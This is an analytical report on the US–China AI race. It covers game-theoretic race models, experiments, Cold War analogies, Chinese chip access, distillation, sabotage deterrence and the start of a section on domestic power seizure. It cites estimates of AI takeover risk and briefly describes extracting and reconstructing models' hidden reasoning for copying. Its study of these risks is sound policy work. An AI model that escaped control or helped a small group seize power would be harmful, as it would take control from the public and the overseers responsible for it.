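| Estimate | Time | Share that four months would cover |
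|---|---|---|
| Amodei, to greatly reduce the risk | One to two years | 17 to 33% |
| Greenblatt, for a substantially lower risk than with three months | Two to three years | 11 to 17% |
| AI Futures Project, the delay in its own plan | Ten years | 3% |

The four-month lead is also shorter than the seven months that Lifland's group would have considered far too short. It exceeds the three months that Greenblatt assumes, but even with that lead he estimates about a 20% chance of a takeover.

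AI could help people get more done in the four months. In the earlier example, where AI did 80% of the work ten times faster, people could finish a project in four months that would take them about 14 months alone. That would be enough for Amodei's year if he meant a year of work by people alone, but he probably expects AI to help as well. Lifland has already allowed for AI's help, so it doesn't shorten his "many years".

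The size of the reserve matters too. If the real lead were nine months, the same three-month reserve would leave the United States six months to spend, or more if the follower depended on copying. If the real lead were four months, spending four months would use up the whole lead and leave no time for the careful handover in the roadmap.

A single company has much less time, since the median leader stays in first place for only about seven weeks. If it keeps three weeks in reserve, it can spend four on safety, which is about the one month that Kokotajlo's audience expected. The leading American companies would all have to slow down to spend the four months on safety.

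## Work out how racing changes the risk

Each of those companies would lose ground if it slowed down and the others did not. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can help work out when the fear of losing ground leads developers to take more risk. Its models of technology races assume that rivals want to finish first, that precautions slow them down, and that haste can cause a disaster. An *equilibrium* in these models is a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. The models can't be used to estimate how likely an AI disaster is, but they help identify what makes a race more dangerous.

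### How much caution a lead allows

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

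Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between them. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by going just below s − Δ, which is then roughly its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). The leader wants to be as careful as it can without tempting the follower to cut corners, so it picks the level at which the two payoffs are equal:

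s − Δ = s(1 − e), so s = Δ/e

If the lead is larger than the enmity, the leader takes full precautions.

With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader chose 0.3, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.2. The follower would prefer that, because its expected payoff would be just under 0.2 from winning, compared with 0.15 from losing.

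Capability and safety have the same units here, so Δ can be read as the lead divided by the time full precautions take. In the table, full precautions are assumed to take 12 months.

| Lead | Share of the 12 months | Chance of disaster at enmity 1 | Chance of disaster at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks (how long the median company stays in first place) | 13% | 87% | 73% |
| 4 months | 33% | 67% | 33% |
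| 7 months (Epoch AI's average for the United States over China) | 58% | 42% | 0% |
| 12 months | 100% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages show how quickly a narrow lead runs out, but they are not forecasts, because the 12 months are invented. At an enmity of 1, the leader can spend time on safety exactly equal to its lead. At lower enmity it can spend more, because the follower would rather lose to a careful leader than win recklessly.

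Winning a close race isn't worth much either. The leader in the example expects a payoff of 0.2, but it would get 0.5 if it lost to a fully careful rival. A real rival might not be careful, but either team in this model would take full precautions if it had nobody to race.

### Number of teams and what they know

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when capabilities vary at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, capability matters more than cutting corners.

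Suppose none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. They all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing, where e is the enmity between teams. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so more teams or more enmity means less safety.

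The other two cases need longer formulas. These are the results when μ is 1, which means a team could gain as much by dropping all precautions as from the largest possible skill advantage.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
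| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams make every case in the table worse except the one where teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry into more companies moves a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

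In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. If they already know their own, learning their rivals' can raise or lower the risk. For example, if μ is 2, two teams with an enmity of 1 face a 33% risk when each knows only its own capability and a 42% risk when each also knows the other's, because teams that discover they are close take less care over safety.

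Public knowledge of capabilities is less dangerous when luck helps decide who wins. In Armstrong's model the higher score always wins, but in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) the weaker side sometimes wins. How often depends on *decisiveness*, or how reliably a small advantage in performance leads to victory. By the paper's formula, a side with an advantage of 0.1 wins 52% of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 73% at 10 and over 99% at 50. In most cases, more decisive races are more dangerous because cutting corners is more likely to help a side win. Openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy unless decisiveness is high, because countries compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart.

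Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed that the two sides were close, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. The same year, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. It still built over 1,000 by 1965. These cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, and the missile example shows a growing arsenal rather than carelessly built technology.

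AI development is only partly secret, because developers can test their rivals' public models but not their internal ones. A government could overestimate a rival's internal models, as the United States once overestimated the Soviet missile force.

Losers can also cause disasters, since they run risky tests. If the loser's precautions count for half of overall safety and enmity is 1, Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula for countries that know nothing about their capabilities gives half the usual level of precautions. Each country's caution slows only that country but also makes its rival safer.

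### When a larger lead makes a race more dangerous

Teams in Armstrong's model choose once, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two countries can wait while they learn more about a dangerous technology. In each period, a country can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The technology is perfectly safe at the highest of three levels of knowledge. At the lower levels, deployment can win the race, fail harmlessly or cause a disaster that harms both countries.

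Suppose both countries have reached the middle level. If they wait until the technology is safe, each has an even chance of losing, for an expected loss of e/2, where e is enmity. A country that deploys the weaker version now has some chance of ending the race at once, and a smaller chance of ending it through a disaster. Deploying is better than waiting if the chance of ending the race, multiplied by e/2, is greater than the chance of disaster. With a 50% chance of ending the race and a 1% chance of disaster, deploying is better whenever enmity is above 0.04, so even mild hostility makes waiting unattractive.

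A country that has fallen behind can't build a version of the technology that is both useful and fairly safe, so it can either hold back or gamble on the best it has. Stafford and colleagues find that it gambles if enmity is high and its technology has a decent chance of working. In that case, catching up lowers the total risk, because the country can then get the same performance more safely. If enmity is lower or its technology is poor, it holds back, and catching up raises the total risk.

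Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite for hostile teams, for whom a tie is the most dangerous case. Teams in their model can't wait for the technology to become safer, so a team tied with its rival can improve its chances only by cutting precautions. In the later model, tied countries still have a good chance of winning with a safer version. In both models, the risk is low when the follower is too far behind to have a realistic chance. Between a tie and a lead that large, a longer lead could increase the risk by making a cautious rival desperate.

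In the same model, a modest improvement in safety can increase the overall risk. Suppose enmity is 0.3 and one country is ahead. If the most powerful version has a 21% chance of causing a disaster each time a country deploys it, neither country deploys it. If researchers reduce that chance to 16%, both countries deploy it at every stage, and the overall risk goes up. A much larger improvement would bring the overall risk down again. These results assume the safest equilibrium in each case, so countries that fail to coordinate could do worse. A leader that uses its lead to make a modest safety advance and then deploys sooner may therefore make nobody safer.

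The size of the gap also affects whether rivals can strike a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize is large, the pact can prevent a race only for certain sizes of gap.

### How unsafe conduct spreads

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, ask whether safe or unsafe development spreads through an industry when no developer starts with a lead. Safe developers lose c from their payoff in every round. Unsafe developers avoid this loss and work s times as fast, but a setback wipes out their gains with probability p. Developers tend to copy whoever earns more. In a short race for a huge prize, c hardly matters, and the outcome depends on two thresholds.

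We can find them by counting payoffs per round and giving the whole prize a value of 1. Two safe developers split the prize and get ½ each. Two unsafe developers also split it, but they finish s times as fast and suffer a setback with probability p, so each gets ½ × s(1 − p) on average. Developers as a group do better by acting safely when p > 1 − 1/s.

Safe conduct spreads only if it also does well in a mixed population. A safe developer gets ½ against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one, because the unsafe one finishes first. An unsafe developer gets s(1 − p) against a safe one and half that against another unsafe one. The safe developer's two payoffs add up to more than the unsafe developer's only when p > 1 − 1/(3s).

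If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%, which gives three possibilities:

- *The chance of a setback is above 78%.* Developers are careful without regulation.
- *It is between 33% and 78%.* Everyone would earn more if all were careful, but unsafe conduct spreads anyway. Regulation helps here.
- *It is below 33%.* Developers gain more from speed than they lose through setbacks, and regulation makes them worse off.

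The last result is more alarming for advanced AI than for a start-up that might go bankrupt. Han and colleagues say the thresholds hold even when racers share the setback, but they still measure welfare by the racers' average payoff. A 30% chance of disaster can count as acceptable in this model because it includes no harm to people outside the race, who would suffer most of the harm from a loss of control over AI.

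Safe conduct spreads more easily when the race is so long that developers care more about the income from each round than about the final prize. Some caution may even be excessive in such a race, because slower work means less income for everyone.

### Racing and pacing when rivals can respond

Developers can change speed when they see what a rival is doing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that do this continuously. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, below the companies' top speed of 1. Whenever the most capable AI is ahead of safety knowledge, both companies face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β.

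If both companies race instead of keeping to the safe pace, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the rate of disaster from racing is below this figure, racing is worth it to them and they can't sustain a permanent slowdown.

Now suppose the rival will race whatever happens. A company that slows down gives up (1 − g)α in growth, because its rival's progress hurts it either way. It keeps racing unless the danger is above this higher figure. When the danger is between the two figures, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and which one happens depends on what each company expects the other to do.

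In one example, α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. The danger is 0.9. If a company with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, the leader's expected payoff is 0.3396 for each unit of current profit. Racing from the start gives it 0.3448, only about 1.5% more. But if the rival will also slow down once it catches up, the leader does better to keep to the safe pace and let it catch up. The leader then loses its whole lead, but both companies are better off than if they had raced.

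A thin lead is an advantage here because the closer the follower is, the less the leader gives up by waiting for it. But if safety knowledge is already far behind, the leader races on, because waiting for that knowledge to catch up would mean too much lost growth and continued danger. So two companies that could have slowed down together early may be unable to do so later.

Pacing is harder when companies can hide their models, because a company that builds in secret has time to gain a large lead before its rival notices. When Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and revealing it, companies keep pacing under moderate danger only if the delay is short enough. This complicates the withheld releases of 2026, because a developer that keeps a model internal for safety may also make its rivals suspect that it is racing, unless outsiders such as the embedded evaluators can check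 whether it is.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic result by assuming that a catastrophe is equally bad for everyone, whoever causes it. The size of the catastrophe then doesn't affect the choice between moving first and moving second, so even an enormous one deters no one. This makes sense if a country believes that the catastrophe is just as likely whether or not it holds back. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the most capable AI, so the leader can reduce it by slowing down, and a high enough danger rules out endless racing. A follower can't reduce the danger by slowing down until it reaches the front. The argument that restraint achieves nothing is therefore weakest for the country or company in the lead.

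*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models how a country's chance of winning depends on the size of its lead. If both countries pause, the front-runner's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. Racing improves a country's odds but lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.85. The table applies this model with σ = 0.1, treating a safety level of 0.85 as an 85% chance of avoiding disaster and assuming that the loser gets nothing.

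| | Level with its rival (Δ = 0) | Well ahead (Δ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning if both pause | 50% | 95% |
| Chance of winning if it races alone | 82% | 99% |
| Chance of winning without a disaster if it races alone | 69% | 84% |

A country that is level with its rival does better to race, because racing raises its chance of a safe win from 50% to 69%. A country well ahead does better to pause, because racing can add at most four percentage points to its chance of winning and brings a 15% risk of disaster. However, the country behind would still want to race, because racing raises its chance of a safe win from 5% to about 16%.

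### People playing the race game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this kind of race on 338 people recruited online and put into pairs. In each round, both players secretly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so games averaged nine rounds. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, but could then lose everything, with a probability that rose with their share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90%.

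Over nine rounds, two players who always chose safe development could expect 59 points each. If both always chose unsafe development, they could expect 61 points at a maximum risk of 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%.

People often chose unsafe development even at 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that players' general attitudes to risk would affect their choices, but the results supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns and found that players tended to copy each other. If a player was level with their opponent and had just played safe, seeing the opponent play unsafe nearly doubled the odds that the player would switch to unsafe.

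The finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers excluded players' first choices. When a player had just chosen unsafe development against a safe opponent, the researchers estimated that leaders were slightly more likely to stay unsafe.

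The rules also gave players who were behind little to fear, because only winners could suffer a setback and it did not harm their opponents. An AI disaster could harm everyone. The experiment is decent evidence that unsafe conduct spreads from one competitor to another, but weak evidence about how a government or a company would use a narrow lead.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to language models and extended it to as many as five players. Adding competitors had no consistent effect across the seven systems tested. Some systems could repeat the rules correctly but lost track of the score or miscalculated the payoffs, so their choices may not have been strategic, and simulated players are a poor substitute for people here.

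Role-playing exercises allow for more realistic politics but less control. In Intelligence Rising, people play the leaders of governments and AI companies over several years of imagined progress. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described what facilitators had noticed in 43 games. Races tended to make the game world less stable. Players reached international agreements, but these were often fragile. The facilitators were reporting impressions of a game whose rules already included dangerous AI, so the exercise is better for suggesting how a race might go wrong than for measuring how often it would.

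### Where real AI development differs

In most of these models, the winner gets all or most of a single prize. AI companies earn money throughout the race, and the company in second place can still be worth almost as much as the leader. Han and colleagues' results for long races suggest that this should make developers more careful. The one-prize models fit AI better if a short lead can turn into domination, so doubting that is also a reason to doubt that developers have such a strong reason to cut corners.

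It also matters whether the race has a single finish line. In Armstrong's model, the team that is ahead when the race ends wins, however narrow its lead. Real developers don't know which AI model will be decisive, so they can't tell when they would need to be ahead to win. But racing can still be dangerous without a finish line. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model have none, and they still race forever if the risk to their profits is low.

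The models also fix in advance how much each side wants to win. In practice, hostile speeches and export controls can raise enmity, while shared projects can lower it. In the first table, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 improves safety as much as doubling the lead. Governments can also change the payoffs, for example by fining unsafe developers, which is roughly how Han and colleagues represent regulation. The models leave out war. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race could make war more likely by encouraging countries to automate nuclear decisions and by making the balance of power harder to judge. A lead that looks safe in the models might frighten a nuclear-armed rival into acting.

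Finally, safety work doesn't always slow a company down, as it does in most of these models. Better security might have spared OpenAI its 11-day pause in September, for example, and careful companies may find it easier to recruit. Where benefits like these make up for the time spent on safety, even a racing company has a reason to be careful.

But a company that takes every easy precaution can still move too fast. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe only while its capabilities stay within the range that people know how to handle. Safety research extends that range, while capability research moves AI closer to its limit. Racing leaves researchers less time to study AI at each level of capability.

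## Find out whether the rival is racing and how it would respond

Most race models assume that the rival wants to win. A real government has to guess whether it does, and the United States twice rushed to build weapons because it had overestimated an enemy's programme.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Germany knew how good their former colleagues were. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt warning that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from occupied Czechoslovakia. The fear was reasonable but out of date by the time the United States was spending heavily. Early in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and German physicists continued with a modest reactor project. That August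 the US Army set up the Manhattan Project, which went on to spend about $2 billion and employ more than 100,000 people.

The Alsos mission, a unit of soldiers and scientists, followed the Allied armies through Europe looking for the German nuclear programme. In Strasbourg in November 1944, it found a physicist's papers showing that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb. The following April it reached a cave in Haigerloch, where German scientists had built a reactor that never sustained a chain reaction. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, recalled telling an officer it was good that the United States would not need to use its own bomb, and the officer replying that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it.

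The Manhattan Project carried on, and it tested its first bomb two months after Germany surrendered. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined only to forestall Germany, left at the end of 1944 because that reason no longer applied. He is the only scientist known to have left on those grounds. He later wrote that some colleagues stayed to see whether the bomb would work, some because they hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some because they worried about their careers.

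A project that began out of fear of a rival can easily outlast the rival. Starting the Manhattan Project may still have been right, since nobody in Washington could be sure in 1942 that Germany had given up on a bomb, and a German bomb would have been terrible. The comparison with AI is loose, because Chinese companies publish their models, so nobody needs an Alsos mission to learn that they are building strong AI. It is harder to find out how fast their government wants them to go, and why.

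In 1958 US intelligence wrongly judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962, and John Kennedy made the supposed "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 election campaign. American spy planes had photographed too little of the country to settle the matter. Satellite photographs helped to show in 1961 that the United States was well ahead, but it kept building missiles. That October a senior defence official publicly announced the American advantage. A year later the two countries came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, which many historians think Khrushchev sent partly to make up for having so few intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union then built far more long-range missiles during the 1960s.

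The estimate went wrong partly because it described what Soviet factories could build rather than what they were building. Qian sees a similar confusion in American debates about China, where people mistake the ambitions in policy documents for existing capabilities. But governments also underestimate their enemies, as the CIA did in 1949 when it expected the first Soviet bomb in 1953. AI capabilities are also harder to measure than missiles are to count, because satellite photographs of a data centre don't show how good the models inside are.

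### What China is trying to build

Beijing wants China to lead the world in AI by 2030. According to RAND's *China's Evolving Industrial Policy for AI* (2025), this means a $100 billion industry that adds more than $1 trillion of value to others, such as manufacturing and health care. Chinese leaders also want AI to strengthen the armed forces, but RAND found less talk of AGI in Beijing than in Washington. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) similarly describes officials who want AI in every part of the economy, where they can monitor and steer it. In *China's AI Strategy*, the scholar Di Dongsheng urges Beijing to use subsidies and diplomatic pressure to get other countries to adopt Chinese AI, which would be a race for customers rather than a race to build advanced AI first.

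Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding that claims of such a race come almost entirely from American sources. They add that some of the people making these claims probably believe them, while others may be exaggerating the threat. Their conclusion rests on what China says and does in public, so it could be wrong if China has a secret programme.

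China's treatment of American chips suggests that Beijing expects the AI contest to go on for decades. It has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200, which Washington allows it to buy, to make companies use domestic chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. A government that expected superintelligence to settle the contest within two years would probably take every chip it could get.

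The strongest evidence that China is racing comes from 2026. When Anthropic announced its Mythos system, Beijing reacted with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us*. In August the developer Zhipu (Z.ai) said it had matched Mythos. Its co-founder Tang Jie had told employees in July that the company would spend two years on AI that can improve itself and would also invest heavily in safety. DeepSeek plans to at least double the size of every department in pursuit of AGI, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*. At an event co-hosted by local authorities, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said he wants a long-term AGI organisation in China, according to NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China's AGI Push*.

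Most of these are companies' plans, and developers like to sound ambitious. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that Chinese companies have come to take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence. Still, Zhipu could pursue self-improving AI without Beijing sharing its ambitions. The public evidence suggests that the Chinese government wants to catch up and put AI to use, and that at least one company wants to go much further. If Zhipu's project worked, Beijing could become interested in superintelligence very quickly.

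### Whether China has the chips

Since 19 November 2026, certain overseas data centres have needed American permission to rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Some that already do so must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

The Hindustan Times article cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth. The institute's earlier figures imply that halving a country's computing power sets it back about 3¼ months. At that rate, losing remote access would put China about 1.3 months further behind, and losing the smuggled chips as well would bring the total to 2.8 months. China is less likely to lose the smuggled chips in the short run, because those already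 in the country will keep working.

Companies differ widely from these averages. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, although Tencent's president still expects delays. Smaller developers have smaller reserves. VOA cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations as saying that if the company lost all its overseas computing power, the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year. Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November, may not appear until 2027.

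China's own chips can't yet fill the gap. The Chinese company CXMT has begun making a type of memory that South Korean companies were shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Huawei's systems can handle long training runs. Kyle Chan expects the American lead to grow in the near term and China to become harder to cut off in the long term.

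### A faster China

Beijing's reaction to Mythos suggests that an American advance makes China try harder. American restrictions can have the same effect. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, the venture capitalist Bob Chen calls the new chip rules, combined with the defences against distillation, a "total lockdown" in the short term, but others in the industry expect these measures to speed up the switch to Chinese chips.

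One argument for keeping the American lead modest is that a very large lead would make chip self-sufficiency China's top priority instead of roughly its fifth. Astral Codex Ten finds this too clever, because it means giving up an advantage now in the hope of keeping it later. That objection is probably right for the next year or two, when China could not make many more advanced chips however hard it tried. China might be able to by the 2030s, so a leader that expects a long contest has more reason to worry about provoking it than one that expects a short contest.

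A developer can also speed up by taking less care, which requires no extra chips. This may be the more dangerous response because it could immediately raise the risk of an accident.

### A slower China

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for slower AI development and continued limits on chip sales to China. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". An editorial in the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). A few days later, Global Times quoted the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua as saying that companies calling for a slowdown "all want others to slow down while they keep running".

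State media are a poor guide to what officials think in private, but Ma's suspicion is understandable. A proposal to slow down sounds less sincere when it comes with measures to hold the other side back. Trump had also just refused to slow down, so Beijing had no American offer to respond to.

Chinese officials worry about AI, though not always about the same things as Amodei. The day after his essay appeared, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published a warning mainly about hostile forces using deepfakes and bots to weaken the Communist Party's hold on public opinion, according to NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes*. China's internet regulator had gone further in 2025, warning that AI might suddenly become more intelligent and compete with humans for control. In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, wrote that AI could threaten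 human survival after an "intelligence explosion", but it did not call for slowing down. jacquesthibs reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called the warning the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

Some Chinese engineers told Mint that the danger felt distant because they were still behind. Qian suggested in the same article that people at American companies may see more dangerous things because their models are more advanced. If so, Chinese developers might become more cautious as they catch up, but that would be too late for a leader that needed them to slow down first.

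China's institutions are not yet set up to do much to restrain frontier AI development. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes a network that represents China in international talks but did not appear equipped to test frontier models itself. Trivium China discusses reported talks between the commerce ministry and three developers about export controls on model weights. Such controls could reduce the spread of dangerous models without slowing work on new ones.

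According to Astral Codex Ten, American caution could strengthen the people in China who want more caution there. That seems plausible, but there was little sign of it in the autumn. Ten Chinese companies launched 16 models in September, by a Nikkei count that NDTV reported, although they must have started work on most of them well before the American calls to slow down. In November, after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said they had agreed to "joint guardrails" for AI. China's account of the meeting gave little more detail. If the United States slowed down now, China would probably keep going as fast as its chips and its access to American models allowed.

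### Copying a leader that has slowed down

In December 2026, ChinaTalk compared China to a cyclist riding close behind another, sheltered from the wind. If the United States slowed down, Chinese AI developers would lose some of this help because they would have fewer new American models and methods to copy.

In ChinaTalk's first scenario, American companies face a limit on resources such as computing power. Each further step in AI capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a large cut sets them back less than one might expect. We can calculate the delay from the Institute for Progress's estimate that 16 times as much computing power gives the United States a 13-month lead and that distillation reduces it to 6.5 months. The result depends on whether distillation always shortens the lead by the same number of months or always halves it.

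| American computing power | Advantage over China | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation wins back 6.5 months | Lead if it wins back half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Cut by half | 8 times | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| Cut by three-quarters | 4 times | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |

The truth is probably somewhere between the last two columns. A follower gains less from copying as it catches up, because there is less left to copy, but the gain may not shrink in exact proportion to the gap. The figures also show the eventual lead, which would take time to reach. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that limiting American computing power would use up much of the lead but probably not all of it.

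The weakest point is the conversion of computing power into months. Astral Codex Ten treats a tenfold advantage as one to two years. At the top of that range, halving American computing power would set the US back about seven months. If distillation still made up as much time for China as before, China would pull slightly ahead.

A ban on using AI to automate AI research, another version of the first scenario, might set the United States back more. If AI sped up research tenfold and only China used it this way, the American lead in chips might not last long. Zhipu's work on self-improving AI is therefore more relevant to this ban than to a limit on chips.

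In ChinaTalk's second scenario, American companies keep building but test their models for longer before releasing them. Suppose copying saves Chinese developers about six months, and American companies hold each model back for an extra six months. Public American models would be six months older, but Chinese developers would also wait about six months longer for new models to copy. The gap between public American and Chinese models might hardly change, while the American lead in unreleased models could grow. The delay would give outsiders more time for testing, but it would not slow the growth of capabilities.

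Theft could change this, because a spy could steal a model's weights before the company releases it. Chinese developers might also find other ways to copy models. OpenAI says its testers' success at extracting its models' hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1% after it improved its defences. But researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved a great deal when trained on these reconstructions.

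Another objection is that China would keep up by using its chips more efficiently. ChinaTalk doubts this, because companies with more chips can run more experiments and so are more likely to find better methods. China's inventions also help American companies. American developers would lose some revenue in either scenario, but ChinaTalk does not think all of it would go to Chinese developers.

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate AI without first reaching an agreement with China. That seems right for longer testing and moderate limits on computing power. It is much less certain for a slowdown lasting years, because Chinese chips would keep improving.

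### Sabotage and war

A rival that can't catch up might try to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that governments could prevent a race by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country tries to dominate the others with AI, they argue, its rivals have a reason to sabotage the attempt, because both its success and a loss of control would endanger them. If every government expects this sabotage, none should make the attempt. The rivals could start with spying and hidden cyberattacks on training runs, then attack power supplies, and finally bomb data centres.

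If they are right, a country that races for a decisive lead risks losing its data centres just before it gains it. The three also want to limit the damage if deterrence fails, for example by building data centres far from cities and making clear in advance how an attack might escalate.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work. Governments can't see their rivals' progress clearly, nobody has agreed on when a project becomes dangerous enough to attack, and sabotage may only delay the project. Nuclear deterrence is simpler because a country only has to be able to hit back after an attack. To hold back AI, a rival would have to find and disrupt the important projects, and keep doing so as the other side rebuilt them.

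The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 backfired by leading Iraq to begin a more determined, secret weapons programme. Unlike China and the United States today, Iraq also had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a rival's AI research while the research still looks harmless. Many leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take that risk again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war between the two countries.

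American efforts to stop Chinese companies from copying American models could make sabotage more tempting. As long as those companies can learn from the models, China has a reason to leave American developers alone. If it lost access to both the models and the chips, it would have fewer peaceful ways to keep up. People who want the largest possible lead tend to leave out this risk. It is not a decisive objection to chip controls, since a government would need to be very frightened to attack American data centres.

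Hidden cyberattacks seem much more likely than bombing because the attacker can deny them. But they are dangerous in a different way during a crisis. Rendall and colleagues describe how one side might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its systems, so both would go to war expecting to win.

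## Ask who would hold the power and who would benefit

A government that risks war to stay ahead in AI endangers all its citizens, but they may not share the power if it wins. "We should be first" could mean that one country should be ahead of the others, or that one company, one political leader, or the few people in charge of a company should have the strongest AI in that country. An American may want the United States to lead rather than China without wanting a president or a chief executive to have unchecked power at home.

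Seizing power within a country may also be easier than dominating other countries, because the plotters don't have to disarm a nuclear-armed rival. They need soldiers, police and officials to obey them, or a way to do without those people.

### How a small group could seize power

In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow ordered a KGB special unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed on its third day. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes this kind of refusal as one of the main limits on governments. Security forces can reject particular orders, and a government that antagonises them too much risks being overthrown.

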